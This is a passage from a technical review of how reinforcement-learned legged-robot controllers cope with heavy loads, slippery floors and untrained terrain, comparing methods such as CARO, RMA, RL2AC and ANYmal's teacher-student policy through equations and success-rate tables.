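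### How CARO detects a load

CARO starts from a deliberately simple physical model in which the robot's body is clamped in mid-air and its legs hang free. For any observed joint motion, the model gives the torque that this motion would require. Subtracting the torque that the controller commanded leaves a residual, with one value per joint:

$$r = M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) - \tau_{\text{cmd}}$$

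Here $q$ stands for the joint angles, $M$ for the inertia of the legs, and $h$ for gravity and the forces that arise from joint speed. The model treats the robot's body as clamped in mid-air, so when the robot walks, the residual $r$ contains everything the model leaves out: the ground pushing on the feet, the body's own movement, motor errors and any load. The residual is far from zero even in an unloaded robot. Adding a load makes the legs press harder on the ground, which increases the residual, most visibly at the knees.

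Joint acceleration $\ddot q$ is hard to measure, so CARO does not compute $r$ directly. A small calculation called an observer tracks the momentum of the legs instead, and moves an estimate $\hat r$ towards the residual:

$$\dot{\hat r} = L\,(r-\hat r)$$

With $L=2$ and 50 updates a second, the estimate closes 4% of the remaining difference at each step, or 64% in half a second. The policy receives the twelve values of $\hat r$ as extra inputs from the start of training and learns how to respond to the residual through reinforcement learning. CARO adds no corrective torque of its own.

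Nothing in CARO's observer is learned, so it has no training range. Yang and colleagues prove that its error stays bounded under any load, as long as the residual changes by a limited amount from one step to the next. The bound is loose, at 24 times the largest single-step change with their settings, and it does not show that the walking robot is stable. More important for extrapolation, the policy learned its response from loads of up to 3 kg, so the residual produced by 11.2 kg is outside its training data and the policy still has to extrapolate.

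The residual also needs no extra sensors. CARO computes it from joint angles, joint speeds and commanded positions, all of which the plain policy receives one step at a time. CARO adds about half a second of memory and some physics that the plain policy would have had to learn.

### Success at 8.4 and 11.2 kg

The table shows success rates averaged over the five terrains. The first row is calculated from the terrain averages that Yang and colleagues published.

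| Added load | Trained range (−1 to 3 kg) | Plain policy | RL2AC | RMA | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2.8 and 5.6 kg, averaged | 5.6 kg is outside | 78.3% | 87.0% | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| 8.4 kg | outside | 1.0% | 44.9% | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| 11.2 kg | outside | 0% | 0.2% | 36.4% | 64.5% |

At 8.4 kg, 2.8 times the trained maximum, RMA succeeded in 84.6% of runs and the plain policy in 1.0%. This is much better evidence for adaptation outside the training range than the A1 trials, because the plain policy was trained from the start without a latent. Counting the robot's own weight, the legs carry 19.6 kg, 38% more than the heaviest robot in training. By the same measure, the 12 kg load on the A1 exceeded its training maximum by a third, so the two results are consistent.

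The next payload, 11.2 kg, brings the total weight to 58% above the training maximum. RMA loses 48 points and CARO loses 23. CARO's successes show that the simulated motors can often support this load, so a physical limit can't explain why RMA trails by 28 points.

These averages combine new loads with new terrain, and only the flat-ground runs isolate the effect of load. Across the five loads on flat ground, CARO averages 94.9%, RMA 92.6%, RL2AC 70.3% and the plain policy about 54%. To average 92.6%, RMA must have succeeded in at least 63% of the flat runs with 11.2 kg, even if it never failed with a lighter load. The 36.4% in the table therefore mostly reflects heavy loads on unfamiliar terrain. By the same arithmetic, the plain policy must have succeeded in at least 60% of the flat runs with 5.6 kg, so domain randomization without adaptation can evidently take a robot to nearly twice its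 trained load.

CARO does worse than RMA on rough slopes, succeeding in 65.0% of runs compared with RMA's 74.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that RMA's training, in which one network learns to copy another's latent, may give a more direct signal on that terrain, but they did not test this. RMA also kept slightly closer to the commanded speed overall.

It is unclear whether CARO or RMA is better at lighter loads, because the study reports CARO's results inconsistently. CARO's mean success rate over all 25 combinations is 88.6% in the text, but the terrain columns in the study's table average 87.1%. If the text is right, CARO's figure in the first row above becomes 97.0%, which is higher than RMA's. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison at 11.2 kg.

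### Where the plain policy gives out

Indirect coverage may explain why the plain policy copes fairly well with 5.6 kg and then collapses at 8.4 kg. As in the calculation for the A1, training with weak motors can stand in for training with extra weight. The heaviest robot in training weighed 14.2 kg. If its motors delivered only 80% of the commanded torque, the controller had to command as much torque as a 17.75 kg robot ($14.2/0.8$) with full-strength motors would need. A Lite3 reaches that weight with a load of about 6.6 kg, so weak motors could have imitated a 5.6 kg load in training but not an 8.4 kg one.

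On the real robot, the plain policy failed at 6.5 kg. The match with the calculation could be a coincidence, since the calculation ignores motion and the varied joint gains. Those gains would extend the coverage further for a policy that receives joint angles but not torques. Still, the calculation suggests that 5.6 kg is a mild test of extrapolation, even though it is far outside the published range.

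Yang and colleagues used that same 5.6 kg to test a sudden change. They had 100 simulated robots walk over flat ground at 0.8 m/s and doubled each torso's mass after three seconds. RMA's speed dipped the most at first and varied the most from robot to robot, but its average speed error after the change stayed near 0.09 m/s, about the same as CARO's, while the plain policy's rose from roughly 0.075 to 0.125 m/s. The methods differed more clearly in turning-rate error, which after the change was about 0.07 rad/s for CARO, 0.13 for RMA, 0.18 for the plain policy and 0.22 for RL2AC.

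Estimation delay alone can't account for the difference between RMA and CARO. RMA's history covers half a second, so a slow estimate may contribute to its dip, but CARO's observer takes about as long to catch up.

### How far to trust the comparison

Yang and colleagues wrote their own versions of RMA and RL2AC and tested one trained copy of each policy. With 5,120 runs per load, the 2.8-point difference between CARO and RMA at 8.4 kg is about four standard errors, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But training the same method again from a different random start can produce a noticeably better or worse policy, and one copy isn't enough to estimate how much the results vary. The 28-point difference at 11.2 kg is less likely to disappear with retraining, though it is also based on one copy of each policy.

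Their RMA also differs from the original. They trained it on flat ground, its latent has 32 numbers instead of 8, and in simulation the standard observation includes the body's true velocity, which the real Lite3 can't measure directly. A heavy load slows a robot down, so an exact velocity reading can itself indicate that something is wrong. This may make the simulated policies more tolerant of heavy loads than deployed ones would be.

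The study has no oracle policy, so we can't tell from the success rates whether RMA's drop at 11.2 kg comes from an estimation gap or a response gap.

On the real Lite3, Yang and colleagues compared CARO only with the plain policy, so the hardware results do not cover RMA. They raised the load in 0.5 kg steps until the robot fell or could not finish. The plain policy failed at 6.5 kg, about twice its trained maximum, while CARO still walked with 8.5 kg, which is 5.5 kg past the training range. The plain policy carried more than half of that extra load without any residual. It did have some information about the load, because the deployed policies received the five most recent observations, a tenth of a second of motion, to reduce vibration.

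The residual made a larger difference in two other hardware tests, each with three trials per policy. With 2.5 kg strapped to one side, the plain policy leaned towards the load and veered off course, whereas CARO kept its heading. After a drop from a 20 cm platform, CARO landed and kept walking in all three trials, while the plain policy always fell. The 2.5 kg load is within the trained mass range, so these tests concern the load's position and the impact of landing.

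### RL2AC in the hands of its inventors

RL2AC's success rate of 0.2% at 11.2 kg contrasts sharply with the results Lyu and colleagues report from their own simulations of the A1. Their robot trained with payloads of −1 to 2 kg and followed a 0.5 m/s command with 19 kg on its back. Without the compensator, it sagged, kept its feet on the ground for long stretches and followed the command poorly.

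RL2AC depends on the gap between commanded and actual joint positions, which in a standing leg reflects the force from the ground. A learned encoder predicts the next joint position $q_r$, the policy commands a position $a$, and the compensator adds a torque proportional to the difference:

$$\tau_{\text{extra}} = \hat K_u\,(a-q_r)$$

The gain $\hat K_u$ changes 1,000 times a second. It depends on how far the joints are from $q_r$ and on the difference between the commanded and measured torques. As in CARO, this part of the adaptation involves no training.

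The comparison policy in these tests already adapts, since its encoder estimates the body's velocity and a latent from recent motion. The tests therefore show both how far learned adaptation gets by itself and what a compensator adds. In a payload sweep from −5 to 15 kg on flat ground, the comparison policy still followed the speed command well somewhat above its 2 kg training maximum, but it slowed rapidly above 5 kg, while RL2AC declined less. On stairs with 15 cm steps, the comparison policy failed at 11 kg and RL2AC at 14 kg.

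Differences in robot, terrain and required speed could explain why RL2AC did so much worse in the CARO study. Tuning could also explain it. Lyu and colleagues raised the weight on the measured torque from 1.2 in the first load test to 2.2 on the stairs and 4.5 on the real robot, while Yang and colleagues report no such tuning. The 0.2% comes from one implementation, so it is weak evidence about the method. The same doubt applies less strongly to their RMA, because it performed well at every load up to 8.4 kg.

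Adaptation to heavy loads does not require learning. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes a controller for the A1 that plans movements from a physical model and corrects the model's mass as the robot walks. In simulations with a 6.5 kg load on 1,500 randomly generated rough terrains, the controller succeeded in 88.2% of runs, compared with 18.9% without the mass correction. In another simulation the robot carried 16.5 kg, so if the simulated motors are realistic, 12 kg is some way below the A1's physical limit.

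### Giving the policy the true mass

In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) gave some policies the true mass in simulation, a comparison missing from the CARO study. Their robot, a Unitree Go2, trained with up to 8 kg of blocks in a basket on its back and had to walk along beams as narrow as 8 cm. In most tests the load sat on the left side.

The full method has two networks that process the robot's recent motion. One estimates the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the loaded torso, and the other produces a six-number latent vector. Ren and colleagues trained versions with both networks, with each network alone, and with neither. They also trained two versions that received the true values instead of estimates, one with the latent vector and one without.

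With 8 kg on the narrowest beam, a policy with neither network crossed in 41.7% of trials. Estimated values raised this to 62.0% and true values to 78.6%, so estimation error already lowered the success rate by 16.6 points at the edge of the training range. The success rate was 91.7% with the latent alone and 95.3% with the latent and the estimates. At 10 kg, these last two rates fell to 57.8% and 69.8%.

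Errors in the estimated mass, inertia and height of the centre of mass were larger for loads of 9 to 12 kg, outside the training range. But performance at 10 to 12 kg also declined for the policy given the true values without a latent, and better estimates could not have prevented that. Ren and colleagues conclude that accurate information does not guarantee success beyond the training range. Their result suggests a response gap, although physics may explain part of the decline, because a heavier load on one side of an 8 cm beam leaves less room for error under any policy. The study did not include a policy trained on 12 kg to show what was achievable.

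The simulator gave those policies a height map of the beam, which is unavailable on the real robot. When Ren and colleagues trained versions that use a depth camera instead, the full method stayed below 50% at 12 kg on every beam width, and the version without a latent did better on the wider beams. At least in these policies, the latent apparently became a handicap well outside the training range, although it had been the most useful input within it.

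With the full method, the real Go2 crossed a 15 cm beam carrying 9 kg on one side. With the version that uses only the latent, it managed 6 kg. When the load was spread evenly, the robot carried 11 kg with the full method, which is 3 kg above the training maximum and close to the manufacturer's limit of 10 to 12 kg.

### A familiar weight in an unfamiliar place

A load can also be new because of its position. In *RINA*, Youngquist and Zhang built their method for "out-of-distribution" payloads, but they tested only masses inside the trained range. They trained on 12 minutes of data from a Unitree Go1 on flat concrete, carrying 0, 2.3 or 4.5 kg near the centre of its back, plus 1.5 kg of mounting hardware. In the tests, they placed loads of 2.3 and 3.4 kg up to 9 cm off centre.

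The robot walks under a conventional controller based on a physical model, and RINA corrects the controller's torques. It compares the torques that the controller expected with those that the robot's actual motion implies, and attributes the discrepancy to the load. A network trained in advance turns the robot's state $x$ into 16 basis functions $\Psi(x)$. A matrix of coefficients $M$ then combines them into a prediction of the discrepancy at each joint:

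$$\hat y = \Psi(x)\,M$$

RINA keeps its network fixed but recalculates $M$ by least squares from the last five time steps as the robot walks. This fits the coefficients to the discrepancy the robot is currently producing, whereas RMA's module has to infer the load from what it learned in simulation. RINA's fit can still only combine the 16 functions that its network learned from centred loads.

Youngquist and Zhang compared RINA with two baselines, the same controller without corrections and a network that predicts the discrepancy directly without refitting. Their indoor results also include centred loads, which provide the control inside the training range that many studies omit. The table averages their linear velocity errors, in m/s.

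| Load position | No correction | Fixed network | RINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, as in training | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| Off centre | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.101 |

RINA's error hardly changed when the load moved off centre, and its advantage over the uncorrected controller rose from 9% to 18%. The fixed network did worse than no correction in both positions, so a learned correction can do harm even with familiar loads. Here it helped only when refitted online. The evidence is thin because each condition was tested for only about a minute of operator-driven walking.

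The benefit also had a limit within the trained masses. The robot had carried 4.5 kg in training, but all three methods failed when that load sat a few centimetres off centre, so Youngquist and Zhang left it out of the comparison.

### Loads that slide and roll

In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot needs information about its load even after training with similar loads. They trained a simulated Go2 with a cube sliding on a plate on its back. The cube's mass varied up to 8 kg, and its friction coefficient was as low as 0.001. A network estimated the cube's mass, friction, position and velocity from 15 steps of the robot's motion, and the policy used these estimates to keep the cube still.

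They compared this policy with an oracle that knew the true values and with two policies that had no load estimator. One trained with the same sliding cubes but received no information about them, as a test of robustness alone. The other had load information available during training and was rewarded for steadying the cube, but its actor received no explicit load estimate.

In the main tests, which used a 7 kg cube, the policy with the estimator performed about as well as the oracle on level ground, stairs and rough terrain, and held its speed better than the other two policies. The policy given load information only during training fell on the rough terrain. When a 7 kg cube landed on a standing robot, only the policy with the estimator and the oracle regained control. On a 26-degree slope, the estimator gave no clear advantage.

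The comparison with the policy trained only for robustness is not entirely fair, because that policy was never rewarded for steadying the load. But the other policy was, and it also failed, so the missing reward can't fully explain the failure. Within the training range, then, practice with a difficult load did not make up for lacking an estimate of it.

Chang and colleagues tested the real Go2 with lead balls of 2, 4 and 6 kg. Every mass in the study lies inside the trained range, so for weight the study tests interpolation. Training never included a rolling ball, but it did include many cubes with almost no friction, which move across a tilting plate in much the same way.

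## Narrow and wide training ranges on a two-legged robot

If robots cope best with loads and floors like those in their training, the obvious remedy is to widen the training ranges to include everything the robot might encounter. A 15 kg load would then fall within the training range, and no network would have to extrapolate. Dai and colleagues tested wide ranges on TRON 1, a 19 kg robot that walks on two pointed feet. Its small contact area makes it more sensitive to changes in weight and grip than a four-legged robot.

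They trained policies in simulation under two sets of ranges and tested them on a heavy load and, separately, on a slippery floor.

| Quantity | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | −1 to 3 kg | −1 to 20 kg | 15 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 1.5 | 0.25 |

Both tests are extrapolation for a policy trained on the narrow ranges and interpolation for one trained on the wide ranges. The load is five times the maximum in the narrow ranges and brings the total weight to 34 kg, 55% above the heaviest robot in narrow-range training. That is about the same overshoot as the heaviest load in the Lite3 payload sweep.

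Each policy then walked for 1,000 seconds in a second simulator, with a new speed and direction command every ten seconds. The success rate is the share of these 100 ten-second segments without a failure, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Trained on | Success with 15 kg | Success at friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | narrow ranges | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide, without adaptation | wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
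| RMA | wide ranges | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| System identification | values fitted to recorded motion | 96.0% | 0% |
| Retrained policy (the proposed method) | narrow ranges, then a model of the test condition | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The narrow policy fell backward soon after the start when it carried the load. Its average joint torque was 31 N·m, within the successful policies' range of 28 to 32 N·m, so it seems to have used the available torque badly. On the slippery floor it completed more than half the segments, although its training included no friction coefficient below 0.4.

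### Why the wide policy scored zero

The wide policy learned to sink into a deep crouch and walk on its knees, which lowers the robot's centre of mass and keeps it stable across the whole training range. Dai and colleagues required upright walking, so they counted the crouch as failure and omitted the policy's speed errors and power use. A failed segment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot fell, and the reported results don't show how well it followed commands while crouching. It crouched in both tests, although only one involved a heavy load.

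The wide ranges help to explain this posture. If the simulator draws load and friction uniformly and independently, half the simulated robots carry more than 9.5 kg, which is half the robot's own weight. About one in 30 has both a load of at least 15 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.25 or less. The wide policy's single gait has to work for these robots too.

The reward also penalized crouching only lightly. Following the commanded velocity exactly earned 2.25 points per step, while sinking 30 cm below the reference height subtracted only 0.09 and each knee on the ground subtracted 0.25. A larger penalty might have kept the robot upright, perhaps with more falls. The zero therefore depends on this reward and this definition of failure as well as on the ranges, and the same ranges could have scored much better with a different reward.

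### What RMA's score measures

RMA walked upright with its estimated latent after training on the same wide ranges, so information about the current condition made the crouch unnecessary within those ranges. This is strong evidence that adaptation helps, though the wide policy's result of zero exaggerates the difference in stability.

RMA's results on this robot are not evidence of extrapolation because, apart from differences between the two simulators, its training covered both test conditions. Being inside the training range also didn't guarantee a high score. RMA scored 70.0% under load, with a standard deviation of 26 points across training runs. Another version of RMA scored 84.6% on the Lite3 at 2.8 times its trained maximum, though the robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

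Under load, RMA's speed error was 0.44 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s for the retrained policy, and its joints used 134 W instead of 88 W. On the slippery floor, the speed errors were almost equal (0.28 and 0.27 m/s), and power differed by about 10 W. Dai and colleagues attribute RMA's weaker results to conservative behaviour learned from its wide training ranges. Errors in the estimated latent could also contribute, and without an oracle policy, the study cannot separate the two explanations. The retrained policy also had the advantage of learning from data recorded in the exact test condition.

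The study does not train RMA on loads up to 3 kg and then test it with 15 kg, which would show how far RMA extrapolates. The policy that the researchers pre-train for their own method may come close to this test, because it uses the narrow ranges and also receives a latent estimated from recent motion. If this is the "nominal" policy they ran on the real robot, as their description suggests, then a narrowly trained policy with some learned adaptation failed every hardware trial. However, they don't present the trials as a test of adaptation, and they train their estimator alongside the policy instead of in a second phase, as in RMA.

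### Measuring the condition first

System identification avoids wide training ranges by estimating the current values before training. Here a search procedure replayed recorded states and commands in a simulator and adjusted the added mass and friction until the simulated motion matched the recording. A new policy then trained on the fitted values. This worked for the load, and the proposed method's success rate was only slightly higher.

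On the slippery floor, the policy trained with the friction estimate of 0.89 failed in every segment. That estimate was more than three times the real friction. The narrow policy succeeded in about half of the segments, although its training range also missed the true value. Its range was closer to the true value than the estimate was.

Friction may be particularly hard to fit because a foot that isn't slipping gives little information about how much more sideways force it could withstand. The two simulators may also compute contact differently, so the coefficient that best reproduces the motion may not be the true one. More generally, Dai and colleagues point out that fitting can only adjust the quantities in the physical model, so more data won't correct a model that has the wrong form.

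The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends a compromise for precise tasks: identify the important quantities as well as is practical, then randomize around the remaining uncertainty. The friction result shows that this depends heavily on knowing the size of that uncertainty, since a narrow range around 0.89 would have excluded the real floor's friction.

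### Retraining inside a learned model

The method that Dai and colleagues propose keeps the narrow ranges and retrains the policy for the condition the robot has actually met. It works in four steps:

1. In simulation, they train the walking policy together with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its last 16 steps of motion and commands. A second branch of the model predicts quantities that the reward needs but the robot can't measure, such as the speed of its body.
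2. They load the robot or oil the floor, then record about 30 minutes of motion. Twenty policies, selected from 320 versions saved during the first step, take turns controlling the robot.
3. They adjust the dynamics model to the recording and leave the second branch unchanged.
4. They continue training the policy by reinforcement learning, with the dynamics model in place of the simulator. The real robot is no longer involved.

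The second step uses many policies because a model fitted to one policy's motion can badly mispredict the motion of others. In one example, such a model predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed immediately in the simulator. When the researchers kept the amount of data constant, the retrained robot's normalized return in ordinary simulated conditions rose from 0.15 with data from one policy to 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320.

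The third step reduced the model's error in predicting forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s for the loaded robot and from 0.15 to 0.085 m/s for the slippery floor.

Even so, the dynamics model is a neural network with limited training data, so the extrapolation problem returns in another place. If the policy tries movements unlike those in the recording, the model may reward it for something that would fail on the robot. To discourage this, the model makes several predictions of each next state, and the reward falls as their disagreement $\sigma$ grows:

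$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \sigma$$

In simulation, removing this penalty lowered success on the slippery floor from 93.6% to 77.6%. Making the penalty ten times as large lowered success to 60.4%, probably because the policy then changed too little. Training also restarts each predicted run after two seconds, before errors accumulate. With 20-second runs, success fell to 12.6%.

For a related reason, *QuadVerse* (2026) fine-tunes an existing walking policy in a simulator with a learned correction. A policy starting from scratch would try many movements outside the data used to learn the correction, while one that can already walk stays closer to that data.

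On the real TRON 1, the narrow policy failed every trial, both with 15 kg and on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with 15 kg and in all five on the sheet. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The study reports no friction coefficient for the sheet, so the simulated value of 0.25 may not match it. Neither RMA nor the wide policy was run on the hardware.

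Retraining can't replace RMA's quick response when someone drops a load onto a walking robot. It takes half an hour of recording plus further computation, and during the recording the robot has to move under a load it can't yet carry properly. The retrained policy is specialized for one condition, and the study doesn't test whether the robot still walks well after the load comes off.

In *LoopSR*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose repeating this kind of refinement throughout a robot's working life. Their reason is also that randomization can compromise performance in any particular environment.

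### Width and caution on other robots

Well before the TRON 1 study, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that unnecessary randomization could make the Laikago, a four-legged robot, more conservative with little gain in robustness. Their policies trained without randomization, yet the real robot kept its balance with 10 kg added while trotting and 8 kg while pacing (moving both legs on one side together). The test was lenient, since the robot only had to stay balanced for more than ten seconds and did not have to follow its speed command. Still, it shows that a policy can tolerate a new load without wide training ranges or an estimate of the load.

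Training ranges can be too narrow as well as too wide. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three widths of training range on TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kg. They varied the mass of its parts by 20%, 40% or 60% either way and scaled most other ranges similarly. In a second simulator with the robot's normal parameters, the forward-speed error was 0.35 m/s for the narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s for the intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s for the wide ones. They attribute the increase in error from the intermediate to the wide ranges to conservative behaviour. All these policies received a latent computed from recent motion, so learned adaptation did not prevent that increase.

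The policy trained on the intermediate ranges succeeded in 94.1% of simulated runs inside them and in 89.5% when the ranges were 10% wider. The exact amount of widening is somewhat uncertain, because the study gives two different friction ranges for the wider test. Many of the conditions in that test still lay within the original ranges.

Another policy did better in both tests, with 99.7% and 98.4%, although its training varied neither mass nor friction. Instead, the simulated robot was disturbed with torques of up to 50 N·m at the joints and forces of up to 80 N on the body, all produced by randomly generated neural networks. Cha and colleagues show that a change in mass, friction or motor behaviour affects the equations of motion like an extra torque that depends on the robot's state. Training with many such torques can therefore cover changed masses and floors indirectly. Going by the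 quantities varied in training, this policy extrapolated in nearly every run, but many of the effects on the robot's motion had probably occurred in training.

### Widening the ranges in stages

The order in which a policy is trained on difficult conditions matters, as well as their range. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the data come from the current policy's own attempts. If training starts with a very heavy load on a slippery floor, the robot falls at once and the attempt provides little information about how to recover.

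A common solution is to start with easy conditions. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the range of variation starts at zero. It grows by 1% of its final width if the robot completes an episode without falling and keeps its speed error below 0.4 m/s, and shrinks by the same amount otherwise.

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to undo a failed expansion. The method widens one group of quantities at a time, such as motor properties or mass. It keeps the new range only if the robot walks well there and still performs about as well in the old one. Otherwise, training returns to the last successful version of the policy and later tries a smaller step. The outer limits are body mass up to five times normal, friction from 0.05 to 6, and pushes that change the robot's speed by up to 5 m/s. Policies that trained on these full ranges from the start never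 learned to walk reliably, whereas the wide ranges on TRON 1 had at least produced a stable crouch.

Training with more kinds of variation did not always help. When all seven groups of quantities changed at once, a policy trained with wide variation in four of them succeeded in 36.8% of runs, compared with 28.1% for a policy trained with wide variation in all seven. Bai and colleagues suggest that the extra groups took up training time with easy problems and reduced the share of useful attempts. But they had chosen the four groups using the same family of tests. On six other combinations, the four-group policy did better on three and worse on three.

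The paper calls its tests "out-of-distribution" because the conditions exceed realistic operating values. Those conditions can still fall within the training range, since the method deliberately trains on unrealistic values. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the wider training range, which lets the method interpolate where it would otherwise have to extrapolate.

Staged widening can also have a drawback for an adaptive policy. In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) trained policies that each control many four-legged robots, with an estimator that infers the robot's body properties and speed from recent motion. Their method starts with a tenth of the full variation in most quantities and adjusts it according to how well the simulated robots follow commands. It also samples more robots similar to those the policy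 controls moderately well, so that training concentrates on difficult but solvable cases.

In simulation, adaptive sampling usually made the policies more robust than fixed sampling from the full ranges. On a real ANYmal, a robot of about 50 kg, the advantage largely disappeared. The forward-speed error was about 0.095 m/s with either adaptive sampling or the best fixed-range method. With 13 kg on the robot's back, it was 0.104 m/s with adaptive sampling and 0.107 m/s with the fixed-range method. On the Laikago, a robot model not used for training, none of the methods achieved consistently high success in simulation.

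The estimator was more accurate with fixed sampling ranges than with adaptive ones. Its error in the ANYmal's forward speed was 0.134 m/s with fixed ranges and 0.170 m/s with adaptive ranges. With the 13 kg load, the errors were 0.103 and 0.148 m/s. Rytz and colleagues attribute this to the estimator being trained on the full variety of robots from the start. Expanding the ranges gradually may help the policy learn to walk but give the estimator less training at the extremes.

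### Falling back on a cautious gait

Since no range covers everything, another option is to detect when the estimate is unreliable. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, do this with an adaptation module that produces several estimates of the latent from the same history. It then combines their average $\hat\mu$ with a fixed latent $z_{\text{rob}}$ reserved for cautious behaviour:

$$\hat z=(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}}+\alpha\,\hat\mu$$

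When the estimates agree, $\alpha$ is near 1 and the policy adapts normally. As they diverge, $\alpha$ falls towards 0 and the policy relies more on $z_{\text{rob}}$. The policy learns to use that latent by training against an opponent network that pushes the robot in the most harmful direction. The robot can keep its efficient gait under familiar conditions and use the cautious one only when needed, whereas the wide TRON 1 policy always crouched.

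This depends on the estimates diverging in new conditions and on the cautious gait working there. In the seven-group test, Bai and colleagues measured a 22.7% success rate for GRAM, lower than for either of their staged policies. They adapted GRAM to their setup without searching exhaustively for good settings, so the result is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of GRAM's best performance.

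## Ground that was never simulated

Engineers can widen a training range only for quantities that the simulator can vary, and most simulators leave out much of what makes natural ground difficult. Terrain can therefore fall outside the training range in two ways. It may be a larger version of a simulated obstacle, such as a gap wider than any in training but with the same kind of hard edges, or it may act on the leg through a physical effect that never occurred in training, as mud or a vine does. A robot may handle either kind of terrain and fail on the other.

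### ANYmal's rigid training ground

Nine months before RMA, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that the four-legged robot ANYmal had walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It had trained only on rigid ground, in a simulator that generated four kinds of terrain.

| Training terrain | Shape | Friction coefficient (mean and standard deviation) |
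|---|---|---|
| Hills | smooth slopes with up to 5 cm of roughness | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Slippery hills | the same | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Steps | square blocks 10 to 50 cm wide and up to 30 cm high | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Stairs | treads of 10 to 50 cm, rises of 2 to 20 cm | 0.7, 0.2 |

Friction never fell below 0.1. The simulator also applied disturbance forces to the robot's body and added noise to its sensor readings.

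Training began with a teacher policy that received privileged parameters, including the height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside force on the body. An encoder compressed these into a latent. The real robot runs a second network, the student, which estimates the latent from the last 100 measurements, or two seconds of motion. The student learned by imitating both the teacher's latent $\bar l$ and its action $\bar a$:

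$$\text{loss}=\lVert \bar a-a\rVert^2+\lVert \bar l-l\rVert^2$$

As in RMA, the student controlled the simulated robot during training, and its weights stay fixed on the real robot. ANYmal therefore adapts online in the same sense as RMA's A1, with a memory four times as long. Neither robot has camera input.

In a forest, Lee and colleagues compared the student with a conventional controller based on a physical model. The conventional controller often failed among loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, while the student never failed. The student was also faster on moss (0.45 m/s against 0.20 m/s) and mud (0.34 m/s against 0.20 m/s). In vegetation it slowed to 0.25 m/s and used nearly three times as much mechanical energy per metre as on moss. Lee and colleagues don't state how many runs or how much distance the comparison covered. RMA's later outdoor trials had similar results on sand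 and mud, but neither set of trials included another learned policy for comparison.

ANYmal's most demanding deployment stayed mostly within its training ranges. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces, two ANYmals completed four 60-minute missions without a controller failure. One staircase had 18 cm rises and a slope of about 45 degrees, which implies treads about 18 cm deep. Both dimensions are within the training range.

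### What the two-second memory contributed

Indoors, Lee and colleagues ran ten trials at each step height. The student did better than the conventional controller both up and down steps. Carrying 10 kg, or 22.7% of its weight, the robot crossed steps of up to 13.4 cm with the student but none with the conventional controller. Training had included these step heights but not the load. On a wet whiteboard, the robot fell with the conventional controller and kept walking with the student.

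These two controllers differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't show how much the student's memory contributed. Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring this in simulation. They trained students with memories from 20 milliseconds to two seconds, five copies of each, and ran 100 trials per test. Memory length made little difference on slopes, but students with longer memories climbed higher steps. Students with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. Under a 50 N sideways force lasting five seconds, the student with the longest memory drifted 35.5% less than the one with the shortest.

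One recorded climb shows the reason for the difference on steps. After the left front foot hit the edge, the student lifted it much higher on the next swing. This foot rises at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, but it can rise 22.5 cm after such a collision. Throughout the climb, the student's height command remained sensitive to the joint readings from the moment of the collision. A policy with a 20-millisecond memory no longer has those readings when the foot swings again.

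All of this took place on rigid ground, with steps like those in training. Nobody ran the short-memory student in mud or vegetation, so the outdoor walks show what the whole policy could do but not how much of that ability depended on adaptation.

### Vegetation as a backward force

Lee and colleagues also trained a decoder, a separate network that reconstructs the privileged parameters from the student's internal signals and had no influence on the walking. When the robot carried the 10 kg load, the decoder estimated a downward force on the body. In dense vegetation, it estimated a force opposite to the direction of travel. On the wet whiteboard, its friction estimate dropped as soon as the first foot slipped and recovered about two seconds after the robot reached normal ground. That delay equals the length of the student's memory, so the estimate probably recovered only once the slips were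 no longer in that memory.

This is unusually direct evidence that training can cover new situations indirectly. Training included no plants or loads, but it did include forces on the body, and the student's internal signals in both new situations resembled those for a force. However, the decoder can output only the quantities it learned to reconstruct, so it would represent any disturbance as some mixture of force, friction and terrain shape, even if none of them fit well. The supplement also gives no range for the training forces, so it is unclear whether the pull of the vegetation was within that range.

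Comparing the outdoor surfaces with the training list suggests which effects rigid terrain could imitate. The table is inferred from that list, because Lee and colleagues didn't test coverage surface by surface.

| Surface | Closest conditions in training | What training lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, snow, moss | uneven footholds, low friction | ground that yields under load and drags on the foot |
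| Rubble, loose boards | steps, slipping feet | footholds that move |
| Thick vegetation | forces on the body, collisions with step edges | a plant that holds on to one leg |
| Running water | forces on the body | a push on the legs as they swing |

Every surface that was never simulated partly resembles one that was. When a blind robot's foot sinks 4 cm into snow, it meets support later than expected, as it would in a 4 cm dip in rigid ground. The resemblance ends when the snow keeps yielding under the robot's weight.

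### Springy ground and sinking ground

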